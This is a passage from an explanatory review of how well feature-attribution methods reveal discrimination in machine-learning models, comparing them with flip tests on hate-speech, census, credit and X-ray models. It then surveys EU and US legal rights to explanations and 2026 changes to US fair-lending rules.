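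But the objection works only when the attribution score is not 0, and only for the question of whether the attribute affects the model's output for anyone. An auditor who finds an attribution score of −0.1 for age still doesn't know whether older applicants do worse, how many are affected, or even whether this applicant would have scored higher at a different age. Answering those questions requires comparing the model's outputs on different inputs, and once the auditor has made enough comparisons, the attribution score is unnecessary.

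Günther and colleagues expect that a large number of explanations could show whether a model uses discriminating features, if each one carries at least some information. They add that collecting more explanations does not help if they are uninformative. By contrast, the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues lets an auditor conclude that even a very complicated model does not use a feature, but it requires a score of 0 on every combination of values, which no finite sample of continuous data can cover.

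### Advice that changes abruptly

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) studied the use of attributions to show people how to get a better result from a model. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within the person's reach would improve the result by enough, the method's scores point towards such a change. They call it robust if a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. They proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

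Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the scores should indicate that making the person lighter still would help. If the person is slightly darker, they should indicate the opposite. If a method's scores change continuously, they must pass through 0 in between, when the brightness is equal. A score of 0 doesn't indicate any change, although a change in either direction would work. On such a photo, the gradient methods they tested scored every pixel 0, while LIME and SHAP gave every pixel the same score, so none of them showed how to increase the contrast.

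The conflict doesn't arise for every model. With a linear classifier, for example, everyone who wants approval should move in the same direction. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of possible changes instead of one list of scores, and they would give up robustness before useful advice. So if an auditor finds that two nearly identical applicants have very different scores, this alone is poor evidence that the lender treats them differently, because the applicants may just have different ways to reach the same improvement.

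## Tests on models whose bias is measured independently

To find out whether attribution scores reveal discrimination in the models people actually build, researchers need a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the scores. They can use a flip test or plant a fault in a model during training. A good attribution method should give high scores where that measure shows a problem and low scores elsewhere.

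### Swapping identity words in hate-speech detection

The most detailed of these comparisons concerns software that detects hate speech, which can wrongly label a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify comments. They also asked three models that can answer questions, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic.

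For each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and calculated

unfairness = | P(original) − average of P(swapped versions) |,

where P is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the original comment. Suppose a model calls a comment about Black drivers toxic with a probability of 80%, and the same comment about white drivers toxic with a probability of 72%. The unfairness is eight percentage points. (With three religions, the formula averages the two swapped versions before subtracting, so a rise of ten points for one and a fall of ten for the other would cancel.)

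They then scored the words of each comment with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. For each variant, they took the identity word with the largest absolute score in each comment and calculated the correlation between that word's score and the comment's unfairness. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted answer, ignored minus signs, and averaged the results. Because minus signs are ignored, chance alone would produce an average slightly above 0, or about 0.04 if the 2,000 test comments on race fell equally into the four combinations.

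These are some of the results for race in Civil Comments:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
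| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Attention weights determine how a language model combines information from different words, and some researchers read them as a measure of each word's importance. The experiments didn't include SmoothGrad or LIME.

The best methods' scores clearly correlate with unfairness, but a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in unfairness, and a correlation of 0.32 for about 10%. Even the best score on Qwen3-4B is therefore a rough guide to how much a swap would change the answer.

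### Why size was easier to detect than direction

The experiment measures unfairness as the size of a change, regardless of its direction. Wang and colleagues think this is why the L2 norm, which also ignores direction, beat the mean for every gradient-based method. The difference is clearest for the plain gradient, which scored 0.50 with the norm and 0.06 with the mean on BERT. The mean reflects what would happen if every number in a word's embedding rose by the same tiny amount, but replacing one word with another, such as "black" with "white", raises some numbers and lowers others.

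Occlusion probably did well because it is nearly the same as a swap. Both procedures remove the identity word from the comment and run the model again, except that the swap puts another word in its place.

On BERT, the norm of Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient's, and even the mean reached 0.45. On Qwen3-4B, the norm did worse than the plain gradient's, and the mean did no better than chance. Integrated Gradients also took 1.8 seconds per comment and about 102 GB of graphics memory on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.24 seconds and 20 GB for the plain gradient.

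KernelSHAP's poor results may be due more to its settings than to Shapley's rule. It took less than half as long as occlusion, which needs roughly one run of the model per word. That suggests it sampled fewer sets of words than there are words in a typical comment, which is too few to determine a separate score for each word. An auditor with more computing time might get better results from it.

A standard test of faithfulness would also have failed to identify the best methods. One such test masks the words with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. On both models, the mean of Integrated Gradients was more faithful than its norm by that test but worse at detecting bias. Occlusion without signs had one of the lowest faithfulness results on BERT but the highest correlation with unfairness. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Tests of faithfulness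 cover every word in a comment, while an audit for bias covers only a few, and masking a word is different from replacing it with a word for another group.

### Choosing the fairer model

A company might want to compare several versions of a model and release the least biased one. The versions can differ a great deal in bias. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of BERT, six of which they had trained with different techniques for reducing bias, and average unfairness on race ranged from 0.50 to 4.43 percentage points. For the newer models, they compared four prompts, including one that told the model not to rely on stereotypes.

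The researchers used a small validation set of 200 or 500 comments to rank the versions by the average absolute score on identity words and, separately, by average unfairness, which requires only swaps. They checked both rankings against unfairness in a separate test set. Some attribution methods produced good rankings for some kinds of bias, but none consistently did as well as the swaps. For the newer models, the swaps ranked the four prompts perfectly.

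Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change the attribution scores, so that scores from different versions of a model aren't comparable. Another possible reason is that a high score on an identity word doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats groups differently. Suppose one version adds 30 points to the probability of "toxic" whenever a comment mentions any race. Occlusion gives both "black" and "white" a score of 30, but swapping one word for the other changes nothing. Another version adds 10 points for "black" and none for "white". The first version looks worse under occlusion, even though the swap test finds no bias in it.

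Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which model versions would have the largest gaps between groups in accuracy, false alarms and missed toxic comments. Neither attribution scores nor the same gaps measured on the validation set predicted this better than chance.

### Language models as judges

An auditor could also ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on race, using two judges: Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked it to list the five or ten words that had most influenced the answer, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity word. For comparison, they ranked the predictions by the L2 norm of the gradient on identity words and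 flagged the top half.

| Method | Flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged almost no predictions as unfair, and the few it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the gradient flagged five times as many predictions, and those were still more unfair on average. The half of the predictions with the larger gradients contained about 98% of all the unfairness.

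This last result seems surprisingly good given that the same score had a correlation of only 0.32. Probably a few predictions changed a lot when the words were swapped and most hardly changed, including many in the top half. A low score was therefore good evidence that a swap would make little difference, but a high score was much weaker evidence of a large change. An auditor could use the gradient to set aside the lower-scoring half of the predictions and test the others with swaps.

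Part of the gradient's success may also come from the model's confidence. If a model calculates a probability p in the usual way, the slope of that probability is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A very confident prediction therefore tends to have small gradients for every word, and swapping an identity word tends to change it very little. The gradients and the effect of swapping would rise and fall together even if identity words were no more important than other words. Wang and colleagues' finding that scores worked best without normalisation fits this explanation, because dividing each score by the total would remove much of the effect of confidence.

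The comparison is also a little unfair to the judges. They judged whether stereotypes had influenced an answer, not how far a probability would move after a swap. They saw only the text and the answer, while the gradient is computed from the model's internals.

### Running the swap directly

An auditor who can compute these scores can usually perform the swap that Wang and colleagues used to check them. With two groups, the swap requires only one more run of the model per comment, far fewer than occlusion needs. It also measures the change in probability itself, instead of a score that correlates with it. The best argument for using attributions anyway is that they don't require a replacement for each identity word. Swapping words can turn "Black History Month" into "White History Month", which means something quite different, while computing a gradient doesn't change the comment.

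Swaps have an even greater advantage for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded these models because attribution methods assigned most of the importance to the intermediate steps instead of the comment, so their results don't show whether attributions can detect bias in such a model. A swap still works if the auditor repeats it often enough to separate its effect from random variation between runs.

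Researchers sometimes compute attributions for a model and also test how its predictions change when they alter its inputs. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. Integrated Gradients gave the largest scores to the clerks' notes. Changing the defendant's recorded race moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.0009, compared with 0.0017 for age and 0.0032 for the number of earlier cases. They conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant information than on demographics. However, when they changed race, they left the notes and the defendant's record the same, and either could carry information about race. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

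Swapping one field can also create a person with a rare combination of traits. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* instead pairs each loan applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome, and compares their Integrated Gradients scores. The aim is to detect cases that comparing decisions alone would miss, where a lender approves both people but for different reasons, such as her income and his collateral. But the method can't be checked against an independent measure of bias, because it defines bias as the difference between the scores. Its main proof also assumes that the model's slopes are nearly constant between the baseline and each applicant. If they aren't, ordinary curvature, such as a cap on the benefit of income, can make even two similar men's scores differ.

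### Ranking decisions by their attribution share

Auditors have too little time to review every decision, so they may want to start with those in which protected attributes mattered most. An obvious measure is the protected attributes' share of the total absolute score for all features. In August 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reported a test of this measure on a logistic regression, a simple model whose output depends on a weighted sum of features. The model was trained on the Adult census data, with high income as a proxy for a successful job application. The protected attributes were sex, race and being over 40.

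The study set all three attributes to the values of the groups it treated as favoured, ran the model again, and counted any changed decision as a flip. It then calculated how often each possible ranking would place a random flipped decision above a random unflipped one. A random ranking would do so 50% of the time.

| Ranking | Flipped decision ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in the applicant's score | 96.3% |
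| Closeness to the threshold | 88.3% |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 67.2% |
| Protected attributes' share of attribution | 26.5% |

The share was much worse than guessing because it ignores how close an applicant is to the threshold. The model accepted only 12.8% of people, so a typical applicant was far below the threshold. If qualifications contribute two points to her score and sex contributes six, her protected share is 75%, but she would be rejected either way. A strong applicant near the threshold might get 34 points from her qualifications and the same six from sex. Her protected share is 15%, but those six points could decide her application.

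The other ranking finds fewer of the people who lost a favourable result than a simpler check would. The study recommends it because reviewing the top 5% of decisions finds 55% of these people. But the auditor calculates the change in score from the same two runs of the model that show whether the decision flipped, and could find all of them by listing the people whose rejection became an acceptance. Most of the other people whose decisions flipped would have lost a favourable result under the new values.

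The study also shows that an itemised explanation can understate the effect of a swap. Changing one rejected woman's sex, age and race raised her score from 28.1 to 66.3, about 38 points. The explanation attributed only 21.5 points to these attributes (9.8 to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race) because it came from a linear approximation of the model.

This test covers a single model, which the study's author trained, and the data don't come from hiring. It discredits the share, but not every use of attribution scores. Swaps also have limits here. Reversing every flip would raise women's acceptance rate from 8% to only 45% of men's, because education and working hours also differ between men and women.

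### Individual cases that the scores missed

An earlier test found that attributions miss many individual cases of bias. Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, trained neural networks on the Adult data and a smaller German credit dataset. They compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which lists the few facts about a person that are enough to determine the prediction.

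They flipped each person's sex, and in the Adult data also swapped "husband" and "wife". This changed 386 predictions in the Adult data and 28 in the German data. SHAP's scores made some of these cases stand out, but LIME's and Anchors' scores did not. LIME's score for sex favoured every man and counted against every woman, so its sign couldn't distinguish the women whose predictions changed from the other women.

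Even SHAP's success would have been hard for an auditor to use. The revealing score was for sex in the German data but for weekly working hours in the Adult data. Some people whose predictions flipped had unusually large scores for hours, and an auditor who looked only at the score for sex could have missed them. Ruggeri and colleagues show this in a scatter plot but do not report detection or false-alarm rates.

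They also looked for people whom the model treated differently from similar people, but none of the three methods worked for this. Each test had between one and 44 of these unfair predictions, among many fair predictions with similar scores. But most of their definitions of "similar" grouped people by LIME scores, so this measure of bias wasn't fully independent of the methods being tested.

Later work by Wang and colleagues found that some scores do track the effect of a swap across thousands of predictions, even though they can't reliably identify each biased prediction. SHAP was the most successful method in 2023 but among the least successful in 2025. The tables that Ruggeri and colleagues used had only eight or nine features, so SHAP had far fewer scores to estimate than it does for a comment with dozens of words.

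### Planted faults

A flip test requires the auditor to know which attribute to flip. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. Their images included hand X-rays, from which a model had to estimate the patient's bone age. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of all the youngest patients in the training data, so that the model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other experiments, they added stripes or blurred the background.

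They verified the fault without using attributions. They added the tag to new images that the model had assigned to other age groups, and counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of them to the youngest group. For a clean model, this figure had to be below 10%. They then compared each method's map of important pixels with an ideal map in which only the tag matters, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

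| Method and model | Bones | Knees | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, faulty model | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, clean model | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, faulty model | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, clean model | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Both methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's results for the two models were practically the same. An auditor who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would have had little reason to conclude that the model used it. Adding the tag to a few images and watching the predictions would have shown whether it did. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

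Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and examines only images without it. They compared a faulty model's maps of these images with a clean model's. The similarity was 0.33 to 0.41 for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which they took to mean that the methods couldn't conclusively reveal an unknown fault. Yet by their own scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Their conclusion is still convincing because a real auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model to compare with, and an unusual map of a hand doesn't suggest that the problem is a tag somewhere else.

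An audit for discrimination faces the same difficulty when a model uses a proxy that nobody has thought of. The 2025 experiments don't resolve it, because Wang and colleagues chose in advance which words to examine. Those experiments also used text, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that their own findings may not extend beyond images.

False alarms do occur with tabular data, though. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) reports a test on artificial data in which only five or six of the 20 features affected the right answer. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared the attribution scores with the known importance of each feature. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings of features, then the percentage of the total score that went to irrelevant features.

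| Rule that generated the data | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.64, 16% | 0.56, 25% | 0.70, 17% |
| Curves and a few interactions | 0.51, 41% | 0.40, 45% | 0.36, 62% |
| Mostly interactions | 0.47, 50% | 0.43, 53% | 0.23, 63% |

LIME did well when the rule was linear, as expected of a method that fits a linear model. When the rule consisted mostly of interactions, LIME gave 63% of its score to irrelevant features. Spreading the score evenly over all 20 features would have given them 70%.

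Some of this may be due to the network. It learned to reproduce all of its training labels, including random errors, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns in the irrelevant features. A method that detected these patterns would be correct about the model but wrong by Katakam's standard, which comes from the rule that generated the data. The standard also multiplies slopes by feature values, much as Katakam's own method does, and that method had the best rank correlation in all three tests. None of the features represented a protected attribute, so the results bear on discrimination only indirectly. They suggest that an auditor should be wary of a modest score for sex when a model contains many interactions.

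### When detection succeeded

The successful methods in these experiments worked partly because the researchers knew where to look, though their knowledge could be incomplete. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues examined only the scores for "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and detection was still almost as good as before.

Attribution scores were also less informative for models whose unfairness had already been reduced. For example, training one version of BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped reduced its average unfairness on race from 3.17 points to 0.50. Wang and colleagues consider the less informative scores a minor problem, since there is less bias left to find. But the same training widened the gap between the two races in the share of toxic comments that the model missed, from 10 points to 18.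 An auditor would not have learned of this increase from either the scores or the swaps.

The best results came from comparing predictions of the same model using scores that measure the size of a word's effect. This pattern held in the Jigsaw comments and in a smaller test of positive or negative sentiment in 1,000 tweets. It also held for two language models not trained to follow human values.

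Finally, some attribution methods became less useful for detecting bias when the developer had trained the model to produce low scores. Wang and colleagues penalised BERT during training for high Integrated Gradients scores on words for race. This reduced average unfairness from 3.6 points to about 2.9, and accuracy fell by less than one point. They repeated the training with other attribution methods and then tried to detect the remaining bias. Occlusion and the L2 norm of the gradient still worked. Attention became much less useful, especially when the training had penalised attention, and Integrated Gradients became less useful when the training had penalised a score based on gradients.

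## Attributions in real audits and under the law

In the tests with planted faults, the researchers knew what was wrong with each model. An auditor with real data usually knows only that one group does worse than another. The cause could lie in the model, the records or the society that the records describe, and the auditor has no known cause to check the attribution scores against.

### Sex and income in three census datasets

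Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests on the Adult data from 1994 and on two sets of American census records from 2023, covering 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. Each model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, which they treated as the favourable outcome. They compared the average attribution score for sex between men and women who received the favourable prediction, then retrained each model without sex as an input.

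| Men minus women | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Difference in LIME score for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference in SHAP score for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Fall in the gap | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |

The Louisiana results are consistent. The gap is large, both methods give sex much higher scores for men than for women, and retraining without sex halves the gap. In the Adult data, an auditor's conclusion would depend on the method. LIME's score of 0.132 makes sex look like the main reason for a gap of 0.165, while SHAP's score of 0.014 makes it look almost irrelevant. Removing sex narrowed the gap by only 0.013.

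SHAP predicted the effect of removing sex better than LIME did. SHAP's differences ranked the three datasets by how much the gap fell, whereas LIME's ranked them by the size of the gap itself. This is modest evidence, since two rankings of three datasets match by chance one time in six. When Papanikou and colleagues repeated the test for race, both methods gave the right order. They explained predictions for only 100 people per group for each type of outcome (50 in Louisiana), so a difference as small as 0.014 could be partly due to chance.

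The LIME and SHAP figures aren't on the same scale either. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to every man's output and nothing to any woman's. LIME's standard software for tabular data records whether each altered copy has the same sex as the person, so it gives every man about +0.1 and every woman about −0.1, a difference of 0.2. Interventional SHAP measures the effect relative to the population average, so its scores for men and women differ by 0.1, the true effect.

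Halving LIME's figures makes them roughly comparable with SHAP's and gives 0.066 for Adult, 0.058 for California and 0.108 for Louisiana. Papanikou and colleagues found the disparities more evident with LIME, but after this correction their finding holds only for Adult.

The same arithmetic explains why averages of absolute LIME scores hid the direction of the effect in the Adult data. If LIME gives men and women scores of about the same size but opposite sign, the average absolute scores for the two groups will be about equal whether sex matters a little or a lot.

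### What replaced sex in the retrained models

Adult has a "relationship" feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". For people with these values, a separate column for sex adds little information. The 2023 datasets have no such feature, and sex correlates mainly with occupation in them. This is probably why removing sex had little effect in Adult but a large effect in Louisiana.

After Papanikou and colleagues removed sex from the Adult data, the scores for marital status and relationship rose under both LIME and SHAP. They interpret this as the advantage for men moving to other features. This is plausible, but the higher scores alone are weak evidence for it. When two features carry overlapping information, a random forest divides its reliance between them, so removing either one tends to raise the other's score, whether or not the information concerns sex. The gap is better evidence,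 because a model that had lost its information about sex would probably not have kept 92% of the gap.

The choice of fairness measure also matters in the California results. Removing sex left a demographic parity gap of 6.4 percentage points. But among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the difference between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. An auditor who used equal opportunity would conclude that removing sex had solved the problem, although it lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

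The scores for race are harder to interpret. In the Adult data, the rate of favourable predictions was 9.9 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. LIME's scores for race differed by only 0.002 between the groups, and SHAP's differed by −0.092. If the subtraction runs in the same order as for sex, SHAP's figure means that, among people who received the favourable prediction, race helped Black people more than white people.

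A third method, DiCE, gave a different impression. DiCE looks for a small set of changes to a person's data that would reverse an unfavourable prediction. Those changes included race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for white people. This difference does not by itself show that race held Black people back, because a change of race could be one of several in the set and might not have been necessary. DiCE also explained unfavourable predictions, while the other two methods explained favourable ones. Retraining the model without race left the gap almost unchanged, at 10.2 points.

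Papanikou and colleagues tested whether the methods ranked features sensibly by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Because all three methods beat a random ranking, they concluded that the rankings could be trusted to some extent. The experiments on hate speech suggest caution, because the methods that did best on a similar test were often not the best at detecting bias.

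### Inequality in the model and in the world

Census models predict income, and nobody is granted or refused anything as a result. If a larger share of men than women earn over $50,000, an accurate model will show a gap. Papanikou and colleagues consider Louisiana's larger disparities consistent with the state's conservative nature, but the scores can't test that explanation because they would look the same if the cause were employers' prejudice, the local mix of industries or the division of childcare. Comparisons with Adult are riskier still, because $50,000 in 1994 was worth roughly $100,000 in 2023, so the older model identifies a much higher-earning group.

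The same difficulty arises with criminal records. Papanikou and colleagues trained another forest on data that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016 from its investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The forest gave white defendants the favourable prediction 32.5 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and women 22 points more often than men. LIME and SHAP scores for race and sex pointed in the same directions. These results concern the researchers' own model, not COMPAS. Their model learned to predict rearrest within two years, so a difference in scores could reflect how people behave, whom the police choose to arrest, or both.

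In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) borrow a distinction between socio-technical and societal bias from the mathematician Paola Lopez. A bias is socio-technical if inequality has distorted the data so that they no longer match what they are supposed to measure, and societal if the data accurately record an unequal society. Developers can fix a socio-technical bias, and anti-discrimination law gives people a way to challenge it. A societal bias calls for political or economic change outside the system. They acknowledge that the line between the two isn't always clear. An attribution score can't distinguish them, as the simulation with understated incomes showed.

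### An employment service that published its weights

There is much less evidence about attributions in systems built for real use than in models that researchers train themselves. One example is an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. Fahimi and colleagues explain that Lopez uses it to illustrate her types of bias. The algorithm explicitly gave negative weights to being a woman, having care responsibilities and being a citizen of a non-European country. Finding this did not require SHAP, because the weights of a simple model are already its attributions.

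The weights showed whether the system used sex, which outcome statistics alone could not have done, but not whether women lost by it. The service sorted people into three groups and gave support only to the middle one, whose predicted chances were between 25% and 66%. It expected people above that range to manage alone and considered those below it unlikely to succeed. If being a woman lowers the prediction by three percentage points, a woman who would otherwise have been at 67% drops to 64% and gains support, while one who would have been at 27% drops to 24% and loses it. The score for sex is −3 in both cases, so an auditor has to run the flip test and count how many women cross each boundary.

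Lopez classifies the lower predictions for women, older people and citizens of non-EU countries as a societal bias, since these groups do have worse chances in the Austrian labour market. She argues that the predictions could be used to diagnose their disadvantage and direct more help to them. The service instead used the predictions to withhold help from the people with the worst prospects. Whether a negative weight is harmful can therefore depend on how an institution uses the prediction, which no attribution method takes as an input.

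Regulators have investigated lenders without relying on attribution scores. New York's inquiry into the credit card used underwriting data, and the Massachusetts case against Earnest concerned the effect of one variable on borrowers. In a case like Earnest's, a high attribution for a college's average default rate could have helped an investigator pick that variable out of hundreds. The investigator would still have needed data on the borrowers to show that the variable led to worse outcomes for a protected group.

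### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people several rights to an explanation, but none specifies a technical method. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case concerned a customer who wanted to know why a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused them a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

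The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. If a company says that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

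The Court's suggestion is closer to a flip test than to an attribution score, and the two can give quite different impressions. For the capped lender, Integrated Gradients gave a man with an income of 0.8 a score of 0.67 for income, but his output would have been the same with an income of 0.6. A lender that told him only that income contributed 0.67 would have left out information the Court thought he might need, namely whether a different income would have changed his output.

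Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the systems that the act lists as high-risk, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026.

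Article 86 may matter less to borrowers than to job applicants, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that for credit scoring, Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a consumer automatically, Article 18(8) requires a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The directive also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. This limit could do more to prevent the use of proxies than any explanation, since a lender would struggle to justify treating an applicant's social network as financial information.

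All of these rights belong to the individual. A woman who is refused a loan can use them to learn how the lender treated her data, but not how it treated a man with the same income or what share of women it rejected.

### Reasons for a credit denial in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires American lenders that turn someone down to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

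The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Without using the word, the commentary is describing a choice of baseline, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for debt:

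| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 15 points on income and 10 on debt, so the main reason is income. Compared with those who just passed, she falls short by 5 on income and 12 on debt, so the main reason is debt. Both answers comply with the rules. The second is probably more useful to her, because it compares her with people she would need to resemble to get the loan.

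In a points system that adds up the factors, the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the interventional SHAP scores. SHAP is therefore a natural way to extend the rule to complicated models. But in models with caps and interactions, reasonable methods can rank the factors differently, and it's unclear what "substantially similar" means when there are no points to compare.

A notice of this kind is a poor test for discrimination. The lender can name a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lawful model doesn't use sex or race, so its notices will never list them. The notice also compares the applicant with an average, while a discrimination claim usually requires comparing groups, or comparing the applicant with a similar person from another group.

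### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has also reduced the kinds of discrimination lenders need to look for. The CFPB's rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

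The first lawsuit against the rule was filed in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The new version therefore applies to lenders for now. The rule's other changes concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, so lenders must still give reasons for a denial.

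Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias. They expect less demand for their services because banks will no longer have to test their algorithms for accidental bias, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Their prediction is reasonable despite their obvious commercial interest, but state law still gives lenders a reason to test. The attorneys general who issued the Massachusetts Attorney General's multistate guidance insist that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress.

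The change makes attributions less useful as evidence under the federal credit act. Suppose SHAP shows that zip code strongly lowers Black applicants' scores. In a disparate impact claim, this could help identify the practice responsible for a gap. Under the new rule, a claimant has to show that someone chose or used zip code as a proxy in order to disadvantage Black applicants, and the SHAP result describes only the model's behavior. A lender's internal audit might help if it had flagged the problem and managers had kept the variable anyway, although they could have known about the effect without intending it.

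In April 2026, three federal banking regulators also replaced the 2011 guidance on models. They withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models as well, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

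In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. But according to a footnote in OCC (2026), the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agents, so an ordinary credit-scoring model falls mainly under them.

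The OCC's supervisory framework creates no enforceable standards (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), but banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). The OCC acknowledges that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and the framework leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged.

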